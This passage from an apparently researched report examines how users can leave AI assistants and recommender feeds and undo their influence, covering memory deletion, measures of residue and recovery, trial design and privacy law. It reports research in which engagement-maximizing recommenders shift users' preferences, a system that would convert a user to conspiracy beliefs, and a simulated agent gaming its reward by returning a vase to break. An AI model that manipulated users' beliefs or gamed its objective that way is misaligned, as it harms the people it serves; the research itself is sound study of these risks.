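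Participants changed their settings 248 times, or about 11 times each on average, though a few people may have made most of the changes while many made almost none. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations and 62.1% of the diversity-enhanced ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalization when they can choose, but the study is too small to support this. It covered only 1,867 recommendations, so chance could easily produce a gap of 3.3 points. Participants also decided when to use each ranking, and their mood at the time may have affected how much they clicked.

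### Interest lists that users can edit

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature shows users a list of their interests in plain language and lets them add or remove entries. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. A language model proposes interests based on the user's recent activity. The system then searches the user's history for posts and videos that support each interest, and drops any interest supported by fewer than three.

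The system stores the user's own additions and removals separately, so later inferences cannot overwrite them. An interest the user added stays until they remove it, while an inferred interest may expire when the activity behind it gets old.

In a review, 393 users judged that about 88.5% of the interests they saw were accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one (41% of rejections) was that the user had viewed the content without being interested in it. Another 29% of the rejected interests had been temporary. An editable list lets people correct both kinds of error, which a system that learns only from viewing would probably keep making.

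Additions to the list clearly affect the feed. On the day users added interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Some matches would have appeared anyway, so Meta also ran a randomized test with a slightly narrower measure. Switching off the parts of the system that act on additions reduced the same-day match rate by 33.5 percentage points. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that earlier research on plain-language profiles had largely assumed that edits would change the recommendations.

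Removing interests matters more for undoing a feed's influence, but the evidence for it is weaker. In another randomized test, a filter for similar content reduced the same-day return of removed interests by 11.8%. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often they still came back.

The list also shows only some of the interests Instagram uses, and Instagram's ranking models still learn from behaviour in a form that nobody can read. Meta also decides what users can ask for. When it extended the feature to the main feed in June 2026, users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Later that month, Meta was testing more controls, but these still left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

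Another Meta system builds a plain-language profile from feedback on single posts. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept general options such as "spam" and added buttons with more specific reasons, which a language model wrote for each post. In a several-month test with American and Canadian adults, dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%. The new buttons had no significant effect on either when the system did not use the answers to change the feed.

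### Feeds from third parties

With middleware, an independent service, rather than the platform, chooses which posts a user sees. It reads the platform's public posts, applies its own rules and returns a feed that anyone can subscribe to. A civil rights group could offer a feed, or a news organization could add fact-checks. Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, has allowed such feeds since 2023 under the name "custom feeds".

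Most custom feeds collect posts that contain certain keywords, so they don't need a profile of the reader. A keyword feed about gardening shows everyone the same posts, so its subscribers can discuss what they've seen. Someone who tires of it can unsubscribe without also having to remove an interest in gardening from a profile. A few creators personalize their feeds, which requires subscribers to trust another party with their data.

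In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky, made by 41,955 people, or about one in 800 of the accounts they found. They used likes to estimate subscriptions because Bluesky does not publish who reads a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked one of its recent posts. These figures don't count people who only read, so actual use is higher. Also, only a few people need to build feeds, provided the feeds are good and many others can find them.

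Bluesky's custom feeds are fragile because their creators are unpaid hobbyists, some of whom also pay for servers. Subscribers could lose a feed if its creator gets bored. Creators also lack Bluesky's detailed data on how people use the network, which makes it hard to improve a feed. Middleware can also create new gatekeepers. In 2024, three services hosted 95.8% of custom feeds, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

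### Memory with limits

An assistant can limit what it remembers by topic, as Claude does by default with health, religion and politics, so people who never open the settings get the more cautious option. But the system has to classify each remark correctly. Nora's doubts about vaccines are clearly about health, while the system could mistake Ines's political views on housing for an ordinary interest in the news.

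Memory can also have a time limit. If Nora's old assistant had deleted notes after a year, the one about distrusting vaccines would have been gone before she moved to a new assistant, but so would the one about her child's allergies. It would make more sense for opinions to expire and for facts like allergies to stay until the user removes them.

A system must remove expired notes from the prompt completely. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) compared two ways to handle notes that the user had since updated or deleted. One removed them before the model answered, and the other kept them but ranked them lower. The error rate, which counted both outdated details that reappeared and current ones that went missing, was 4.04% with removal and 19.66% with lower ranking. About 29% of the outdated details appeared in answers when the system ranked them lower, and none did when it removed them.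 Removal did not make the model worse at recalling current details.

Shu tested one small model, in an experiment that replaced a planned one because the planned one had design faults. The system also had information in advance about which notes were out of date. Such notes are hard to identify when someone mentions a change of mind only in passing, as Nora did.

A stricter design saves nothing without the user's permission. In Dash and colleagues' data, only 25 of the 65 people with ChatGPT memories had made a detectable request for one. If ChatGPT had waited for a request, the other 40 would have had no saved memories. Asking permission would avoid this, but it could interrupt people often. ChatGPT saved about one memory for every 11 messages in the conversations that produced them. Many users would probably start approving the prompts without reading them, so a weekly list of proposed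 memories might work better.

Dash and colleagues also developed Attribution Shield, which warns users before they send a message. It predicts what an assistant might infer about the user, flags sensitive inferences and suggests a different wording. For example, someone could ask how doctors treat ulcerative colitis without mentioning that they have it. In tests, over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the inference while keeping the original intent.

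The designs differ in how much they ask of the user:

| Design | Who decides what is stored | What happens by default | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated recommender | The user's device keeps the history; the user can stop sharing model changes | The device contributes to the shared model | Future sharing, but not past contributions |
| Instagram's interest list | Meta infers interests; the user adds or removes them | Inferred interests shape the feed | Any interest on the list |
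| Bluesky custom feed | The feed's creator | Nothing until the user opens or adds the feed | The subscription |
| Memory limited by topic | The assistant, within permitted topics | In Claude, sensitive topics stay out | Permission for a topic, saved notes |
| Memory limited by time | The assistant, until a note expires | Old notes disappear | Notes that have not yet expired |
| Memory that needs permission | The user | Nothing is saved | Saved notes |

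### How many people use the controls?

Very few people on large platforms set their own personalization. Most platforms report that at most a few percent of people actively use controls other than following accounts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). These figures come from the companies and predate controls such as Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues do not report how many Instagram users edit their interests. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was seeking outside experts to help find out how often people use such options.

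Surveys suggest more interest. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports that about 20% of 6,217 people in six countries said they would opt out of personalized recommendations. The two figures are not directly comparable because opting out is only one kind of control, but many people who say they would opt out probably never do.

Some users may not know that they can change their settings. *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (2024) cites American research in which users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not realize how much they could change. Others may expect the settings to be useless. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*. Few had explored their settings, and some said they had not expected them to help. Some people surely leave the settings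 alone because they like their feed. The 22 volunteers in the film study were far more active, probably because they had joined a study of user control.

### Defaults and reminders

When few people change a setting, its default determines what nearly everyone gets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely give feedback will mostly get Meta's standard ranking. One response is to choose defaults that protect people who do nothing, such as keeping sensitive topics out of memory and letting old opinions expire.

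Companies that earn money from attention have a reason to choose other defaults, since they may lose revenue by giving people what they ask for. *Bonsai* (2025) cites a long-running Twitter test in which people with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In Meta's tests of partly chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Even feeds that follow users' stated interests may hold attention less well. Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each.

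A default can also override a choice someone has already made. Fabbri describes how Facebook and Instagram returned users to a feed based on profiling whenever they reopened the app, until a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve the choices of users in the Netherlands.

Reminders may help people who would otherwise forget their settings. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in which they could write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts". For some of them, the extension also asked short questions as they watched and periodically summarized what they had been viewing. Over ten days, those who got the questions and summaries refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The others averaged 0.14, or about one change across the whole group. People rated the two versions about equally easy to use.

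Videos that participants wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with reminders and 20.3% without them. This difference was largely because Compass regularly simulated viewing to teach YouTube's algorithm the person's preferences, while the comparison group had to start that process themselves and seldom did. The trial was too short to show whether people would start ignoring the questions after a few months.

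### Choosing a narrower feed

People may use their control to shut out views they dislike. In the YouTube experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, people's own choices were on average more partisan than the recommendations. A user who writes "only conservative news" or "only progressive news" could get a narrower feed than the algorithm would have supplied.

That user can at least read the instruction later and change it, which is much harder when an algorithm has gradually narrowed the feed. Designers can also make variety easy to choose. Wu and colleagues showed people a mock-up that let them schedule unfamiliar content, for example as 30% of the feed between 10 and 11 p.m. at weekends. Seven of the 19 participants said they would choose this feature if they could keep only one. They never used it in a real feed, so it is unclear whether they would have kept it switched on. In the film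 study, people clicked on the more varied recommendations almost as often as on the standard ones, which suggests that variety need not make a feed much less appealing.

### Writing down tastes that have already changed

Suppose a year of diet videos has given someone a lasting taste for them. If an app then asks what they want to see, they will write "diets". On Instagram, that entry would stay until they removed it, whereas an interest the app inferred could expire. An editable profile can therefore preserve an influence that the app might otherwise have dropped. Compass has a similar weakness because it bases its suggested preferences partly on what people have been watching.

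One remedy is to record people's settings before they have used a system for long. On her first day, Ines might have asked her assistant to give her both tenants' and landlords' arguments. If it showed her that instruction again every few months, next to her current settings, she could see what had changed and decide which version to keep. Users seem to want to set preferences in advance and to be able to return to the original state after changing settings. In a survey of 179 students that Drzyzga described in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), each option had a median importance of 4 out of 5.

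Regular reviews would also help with the clutter that builds up in any profile. In two studies of a tool for building Bluesky feeds, *PILOT* (2025) found that quick reactions helped people steer their feeds while browsing, but that they needed more detailed views to understand and repair accumulated preferences.

Old settings should not automatically override new ones, because new users often don't know what they will want, and some later change their minds for good reasons, as Ruth did about the moon landings. Ines also cannot tell from the first-day record whether the assistant caused a change.

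## Measuring reversibility

Comparing an AI system's users with similar people who never used it shows how much the system changes people on average. If researchers repeat the comparison after some users leave, they can also estimate how much of the change goes away.

A full assessment needs three measures. For system residue, researchers compare how a system treats a former user with how it treats someone it has never had data about. For personal residue, they compare the beliefs, wants and habits of former users with those of people who never used the system. For exit itself, they measure what people lose by leaving and whether those who try succeed.

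Averaging the three would hide serious failures. In this invented comparison, every system averages 70%:

| System | Influence of the old profile removed | Change in beliefs reversed | People who tried to leave and succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with thorough deletion | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| Feed with middling results | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Companion that is hard to leave | 90% | 90% | 30% |

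The assistant retains nothing about its users, but most of its influence on them remains. Most people who try to leave the companion fail. Its 90% figure for beliefs covers only those who succeeded, who were probably the least attached.

To measure how hard it is to leave an AI system, researchers could follow people who say they want to leave and record how many have left a month later, how long it took and what they lost. They could also ask what payment people would accept to leave, but that amount would partly reflect how good the product is. It would be better to ask about switching to an equally good rival, since that payment would cover only the trouble of moving and the loss of a history or attachment.

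### What a system still does after exit

A test of system residue needs three matched accounts. One tells an assistant something and keeps the record, another tells it the same thing and then deletes everything, and the third never mentions it. Suppose the fact is that the user distrusts vaccines, and the testers ask every account the same health questions. The answers sound doubtful about vaccines 80% of the time for the account that kept the record, 26% for the one that deleted it and 8% for the never-exposed one. The share of the influence that remains is

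(26 − 8) / (80 − 8) = 25%

Earlier tests each left out one of these accounts. FORGETMENOT left out the account that was never exposed to the secret, and AfterDeleteBench left out the account from which the secret was never deleted. Saleh and colleagues note that their results therefore cannot show what fraction of the information survived deletion.

Old information can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, looked for such effects in the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

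difference = Σ p_never(w) × log(p_never(w) / p_deleted(w))

Here p_never(w) is the probability of word w when the model never stored the record, and p_deleted(w) is its probability after deletion. In one of Ramesh's test conversations, a user mentions three bicycles, later reports owning four, and then asks the assistant to forget the update. Suppose a model that never stored the update would answer "three" with 90% probability and "four" with 10%, while the model after deletion would give those answers with 60% and 40% probability. Both would usually answer "three", but the difference is 0.23, so the update still has some influence.

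Ramesh modified Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to store each exchange in its own labelled rows of memory. Deleting an exchange removed its rows and recalculated how much weight to give the rest. The result matched an independent recalculation almost exactly, so the deletion had worked as designed. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. The model had computed some of the remaining rows while the deleted exchange was still in the conversation, so they could carry traces of it. Confirming that a deletion worked as designed therefore doesn't show that it restored the state the system would have been in without the exchange.

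Even perfect agreement between answers would not prove that a company had stopped using the data. *Beyond Private Training* (2026) found that faiss, a widely used search library, can leave a deleted record out of its results but still read it on nearly every query. The record may have little effect on what the user sees, but exit also means that the company stops using the user's data, and only inspecting the system's inner workings can confirm that.

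Feeds are harder to test because they often find content by several routes at once. *FunnelAudit* (2026) describes a film recommender that left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Switching off one route did not bring the film back, but switching off the same route after another change did. Similarly, an old interest could remain in one part of a feed after engineers removed it from another. A separate tool, RecAudit, tests whether a recommender keeps a user's behavioural profile after the user withdraws the data.

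### How far people recover

For personal residue, recovery can be defined as

recovery = 1 − (gap after exit / gap before exit)

Each gap is the difference between the average user and the average person in the comparison group at the same time. Suppose researchers measure support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | At the start | Just before exit | Some months after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
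| Users | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Gap | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Recovery is 1 − 4/7, or 43%. People who never used the system had meanwhile moved from 50 to 52, perhaps because of the news, so the former users, now at 56, are only 4 points from where they would otherwise be. The users' scores alone, which rose 8 points and then fell 2, would give a recovery of 25%. That figure is too low because it assumes that the users should return to 50.

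Recovery can exceed 100%. If the former users had fallen to 50, they would be 2 points below the comparison group, and recovery would be 129%. Recovery is negative if the gap grows after exit, for example because people keep following accounts that the system introduced them to.

The recovery percentage can mislead without the gaps before and after exit. A system whose gap shrinks from 20 points to 4 has a recovery of 80%, while one whose gap shrinks from 5 points to 4 has a recovery of 20%, although both leave a gap of 4 points. When the gap before exit is close to zero, the percentage means almost nothing.

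Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. An assistant that strengthens whatever each user already thinks would push users' views further apart without changing the average. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring each person's change from −100 to +100, where positive numbers mean movement towards the AI's position. This score can't be used for a comparison group that never used the AI, because those people have no AI position to measure against. Researchers could instead score everyone's movement relative to their own first answer.

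This formula tracks only one of the four possible goals for undoing a person's changes, which is to return them to the state they would be in without the system. It therefore counts Ruth's correct belief about the moon landings as residue, so researchers should also report accuracy on questions of fact. They could test people's ability to reconsider by giving everyone the same new evidence at the end of a study. If the comparison group moved 6 points in response and former users moved only 2, the system may have made its users less open to evidence.

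### A trial with three groups

There appears to be no published trial that measures recovery in this way. In the X experiment, for example, nobody turned the algorithm on and later off. A suitable trial could run for a year:

1. Researchers recruit people who have not used the product and randomly assign a third of them to stay off it.
2. Everyone else uses it for six months.
3. Researchers then randomly assign half of the users to stop and delete their profiles, while the other half carry on.
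4. All three groups answer the same questions at the start, at six months and at the end of the year.

The people who keep using the product show whether leaving made a difference. If their average also fell from 58 to 56, the effect was fading anyway and leaving did nothing. Waiting until the sixth month to decide who leaves prevents people from using the product differently because they expect to give it up.

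The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect 0.12 standard deviations, the effect of turning on X's algorithm, each group needs about 1,090 people. But if half of that effect reversed after exit, the people who left would differ from each of the other groups by only 0.06. Detecting that takes about 4,360 people per group, or roughly 13,000 in total.

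Gauthier and colleagues report that the survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 people for the X experiment and that about 37% of them finished it. At that rate, recruiting enough participants for the trial would mean contacting about 35,000 people.

Even then, the estimate of recovery would be rough, because it divides one uncertain number by another. With 4,360 people per group, an estimated recovery of 50% could be wrong by nearly 40 percentage points either way. If people's opinions before the trial had a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for those earlier opinions would give the same precision with about half as many people.

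### Problems the trial would face

People who drop out may differ from those who stay. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others, and Gauthier and colleagues found that the difference did not explain their results. The gap could be much larger in a trial of companion apps, since the most attached users might refuse to leave. Researchers should keep trying to survey everyone and count people in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. They can also calculate a cautious figure by assuming that nobody who went missing recovered. If 22% of the people assigned to leave went missing, a measured recovery of 43% would fall to about 33%.

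Some people will also stay in the trial but ignore their instructions. About 85% of the X participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The effect of 0.12 already reflects this, because it is an average over everyone assigned. If only 70% complied in a longer trial, the measured effect would be smaller and the sample would need to be nearly 50% larger.

The trial also raises ethical problems, because it would deliberately expose people to an influence that may last. Gauthier and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, and their participants consented. A longer trial should use ordinary products that people could choose anyway, never instruct a system to mislead participants, and let them quit at any time. People assigned to leave a companion may grieve, so researchers should warn them beforehand and offer a gradual ending. The trial helps and pays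 people to leave, so measuring how hard it normally is to leave would require a separate study.

The product may change during the year. If a new model is released in month eight, everyone still using the product gets it at the same time, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. Researchers could use an open model that never changes, but they would then be testing something fewer people use. Results also go out of date, and publication can be slow. The results of the X experiment appeared more than two years after it ended.

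Beliefs also spread between friends. If users persuade people in the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the system seems to have had less influence than it did. Researchers can limit this by assigning whole schools or circles of friends to the same condition, but people in such groups resemble one another, so each adds less information. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members, the trial would need almost twice as many people. After exit, friends who still use the system may sustain its influence, so researchers should also record how many of each person's friends use it.

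The survey itself can influence people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Asking every group the same questions equally often reduces this problem, and researchers could also survey some people in each group only at the end.

### Can users steer a feed back?

Researchers can examine the design of a feed much sooner than they could complete such a trial. One method tests whether users could change their recommendations if they tried. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable if some permitted change to a user's ratings would lead the system to recommend it. For each user and item, they look for the ratings that

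minimize the cost of changing the current ratings

subject to the system recommending the item

If no set of ratings would make the system recommend an item, the user cannot reach it. If several sets would, the one that requires the smallest change shows how hard the item is to reach. For example, the user might have to change two old ratings. Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items the user can reach.

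One study tested film recommenders on a catalogue of 10,681 films. In the smallest model, about 60% of the films passed a test showing that some user with a short history could reach them, compared with about 99% in the largest models. The films that failed were mostly less popular. The effect of a long history depended on which ratings users could change. Users who could change all their old ratings could generally reach more films if they had rated more. But users who could only react to new recommendations could reach slightly fewer, because their old ratings limited how much new ones could change their recommendations. This is a good argument for letting people edit their history.

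Many feeds choose partly at random, so an item is more or less likely to appear instead of simply being in or out of reach. For these, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, calculate the highest probability that a user could give an item:

highest probability = max over the user's possible actions of P(system recommends the item)

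They also divide this by the item's ordinary probability to get its "lift". If a gardening video normally has a 0.5% chance of appearing and the user could raise that to 4%, the lift is 8. The calculation needs no theory of how people behave because it covers only the best case. But it can make a feed look easier to steer than it is, because the best case might require ratings that nobody would think of giving.

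*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several rounds of recommendations. It measures what users could reach through their future reactions, and what they could have reached by now if they had reacted differently in the past. Auditors can estimate both without seeing the code. The paper also measures stability, which is how much other people's ratings can change a user's recommendations. This matters because a user can't undo what others have done.

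More recently, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, had a team of 26 AI agents pose as users and try to steer a system to as many items of a chosen kind as possible. After 200 rounds, their method levelled off at about 55% of the target items. After 20 rounds, it had found 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the film noir. One person would probably find fewer than the team. The test systems were built on public data about films and toys. A live platform may change during the test or block accounts that behave oddly.

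Auditors could use reachability to measure system residue by comparing a reset account with a new one. If a new user could raise the chance of seeing a gardening video to 10%, but a user with a reset profile could raise it only to 4%, the reset would not have removed all the residue. None of these methods can show whether a user still wants to see gardening videos after a year of diet videos.

### Choosing a baseline

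Other researchers try to estimate the change in the user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. Before a new recommender is launched, they use the model to predict how it would shift people's preferences.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed these users towards a narrow range of tastes. The items they chose scored 7.49 by their new tastes but −0.08 by their original ones. When the researchers penalized the recommender for shifting preferences, the items scored 5.28 by the new tastes and 6.21 by the original ones, so the recommender lost some engagement but matched the original tastes far better. Real people's preferences may change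 in more complicated ways, and no one can observe their true preferences to check the predictions.

The penalty depends on a baseline, which is the set of preferences people are assumed to have without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues used both users' original preferences and those they would develop with a feed of random items. They warn that relying only on the original preferences would produce a system that tries to stop people from changing. A random feed allows change, but it also influences people, and most real people would soon stop using it.

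*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as influencing a person if their preferences develop differently than they would with a baseline system that does nothing. In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these values will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

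The paper compares eight objectives for an AI system and finds that none handles such cases well. Judging outcomes by Bob's first preferences can lock in whatever he wanted at the start, while judging by his last preferences gives the system an incentive to change them. A rule that permits only what every possible version of Bob would accept often leaves the system unable to do anything.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a similar problem in software agents that move objects around small simulated worlds. Their measure, relative reachability, counts how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states of the world:

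penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The penalty distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, which a test of whether the agent can restore the starting state does not. For a person, a similar measure would count the opinions they could no longer come to hold. This would be close to measuring their ability to reconsider, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a human mind.

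Krakovna and colleagues' experiments show how a poor baseline can cause harm. In one simulated world, a diner is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish away, because eating the sushi can't be undone. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The researchers avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

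The right baseline depends on what the system is for. Kanwal and Tran propose one limit on how far people's preferences may differ from the baseline at any time, and another on the total difference over time. For an AI tutor, they suggest the baseline could be a human tutor, since the point of tutoring is to change people. They treat the choice of baseline as a value judgment that data alone cannot settle. Their proposal compares average preferences, so it too could miss an assistant that pushes different people in opposite directions.

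| Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's earlier views | Treats all later change as influence |
| A random feed | Also influences people, and few would keep using it |
| No use of the system | People may use something similar instead |
| An ordinary alternative, such as a human tutor | Someone must decide which alternative is acceptable |

For the three-group trial, the most practical comparison group is people who do not use the assistant being tested, but researchers must record what they use instead. If they turn to another assistant with the same slant, the gap between the groups will be small and the first assistant will look harmless. Adding a group that uses ordinary web search would help reveal this, but would require another 4,360 people.

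### Would a target push beliefs back?

If providers had to achieve 90% recovery, a company could send departing users articles against whatever its assistant had encouraged them to believe, or have the assistant argue the opposite case during their last few weeks of use. Recovery would rise, but the company would have achieved it by influencing the same people a second time, much as the agent met its target by returning the vase to the belt.

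This is a strong objection to making recovery a target. A target for the remaining gap would be somewhat better, because a company could meet it by influencing people less in the first place. But the company could still meet it by pushing people back toward their earlier beliefs.

The objection applies much less to targets for the other two measures. A company can reduce system residue by deleting data more thoroughly and lower the cost of exit by making it easier to leave, and neither requires changing anyone's mind. Companies might still cheat, for example by taking more care with accounts they recognize as tests, so auditors should use accounts that look ordinary.

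Recovery is more useful for judging a design. Suppose independent researchers found that, a year after exit, the gap was 4 points for users of a more agreeable version of an assistant and 1 point for users of a less agreeable version. The company could choose the less agreeable version for future users without contacting former ones. People who had already left could see the results and decide whether to look for opposing arguments themselves.

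## Enforcing exit and reversibility by law

Laws already require some companies to delete personal data, hand over a copy of it, or offer a feed that does not use a profile, but none of these laws requires a company to reverse a change in someone's beliefs. Legislators wrote most of them before assistants had memories, so regulators and courts must work out how they apply to an assistant's notes and summaries about a user, or to a model.

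### Erasure under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased if one of six grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists them in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Two matter most to someone leaving an assistant: the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or the user has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The company can refuse in five situations, for example when a law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

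This right probably covers an assistant's memory. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an application typically saves memories in searchable storage, which may look to a lawyer like any other database of personal information. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. Nora could therefore ask the company to correct the note "User distrusts vaccines" rather than erase it.

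The law is less clear about how far erasure must reach. A reply that warns about swimming in the Seine also reveals where the user lives, so it may be personal data too. But Article 17 has no rule like Ohrimenko's for tracing which replies depended on a deleted message. The problem grows when an assistant works through other companies' services. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes an assistant that remembers a search for a physical therapist and later uses it in an application for disability support. By then the information may be stored in scheduling, mapping and health care tools, and the user may not know which company to ask.

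The right can extend to models. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. Authorities can use this power to punish unlawful training, but it does not oblige a company to retrain its model whenever a user leaves.

Users can check a deletion by asking for a copy of any data the company still holds, though they must trust that the copy is complete. Outside researchers can question the assistant, as Jarin and colleagues did. Only the authorities can demand access to the company's systems, and they seldom seem to test deletion that way. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organizations handle erasure, mostly by questionnaire. The 764 organizations that replied described their own practices, and the authorities rated their compliance "average".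 Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups, and several found organizations that claimed to anonymize data but had only masked part of it. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations.

Penalties can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's example fines are much smaller: €75,000 for a Finnish parking company, which a court cut to €70,000, and €6,000 for a Dutch company that ignored removal requests. Authorities may also close a case without a penalty if the company deletes the data during the investigation. This helps the person who complained, but not other users whose data the company handled the same way.

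The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and simplify the rules for training AI. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that critics call the training provision a blanket permission and that the groups in the European Parliament still disagreed widely that month. Governments and Parliament must agree on a text before the amendments can become law.

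### California's deletion right

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it "has collected from the consumer", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The act treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, as Loomba and Leong note, but a company produces an inference itself instead of collecting it from the consumer. The company could therefore argue that it must delete Nora's remark about vaccines but may keep the conclusion it drew from the remark.

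Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" (Francis, Do and Gray, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*). An earlier version, analysed by the Senate committee, named model weights. California's privacy agency saw the bill as underscoring existing law, according to Mahoney's 2024 memo, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. The trade association CCIA (2024) objected that treating an AI system as a format for storing information would only confuse businesses and consumers about their duties and rights.

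The phrase about output could make compliance easier to test, because anyone can question a system and see what it outputs. However, a company could also put a filter in front of a model, leave the weights unchanged, and argue that the system can no longer output the information. The filter might keep the information from affecting answers if it also blocks indirect effects, but it would not protect anyone against a data breach.

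Recent enforcement in California has often concerned data sharing. In November 2026, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it gave website visitors' information to advertisers without offering an opt-out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. The state also runs a service that lets people send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. The service does not reach the AI assistant a person uses, because brokers sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

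### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a stronger remedy, algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy models it built with data it should not have had. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected Facebook users' data. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from those data.

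The Everalbum case comes closest to that of a user leaving a service. According to the FTC, the company promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos, along with the models it had developed from its users' photos and videos. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the company also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC said it would make public.

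Regulators and private litigants have since applied the remedy more widely, and the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* examines which harms it suits. Destroying a model is a suitable remedy when a company obtained it by breaking a promise, because the company loses what it gained. It does little for people the model has already influenced, since destroying a recommender does not reverse changes in their tastes.

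The FTC has become more reluctant to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view these remedies as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the agency reached a settlement that required no deletion with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014.

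Clarifai says it deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos, then told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The public evidence for the deletions is the company's own statements, made 12 years after it received the photos.

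### When a court orders a company to keep chats

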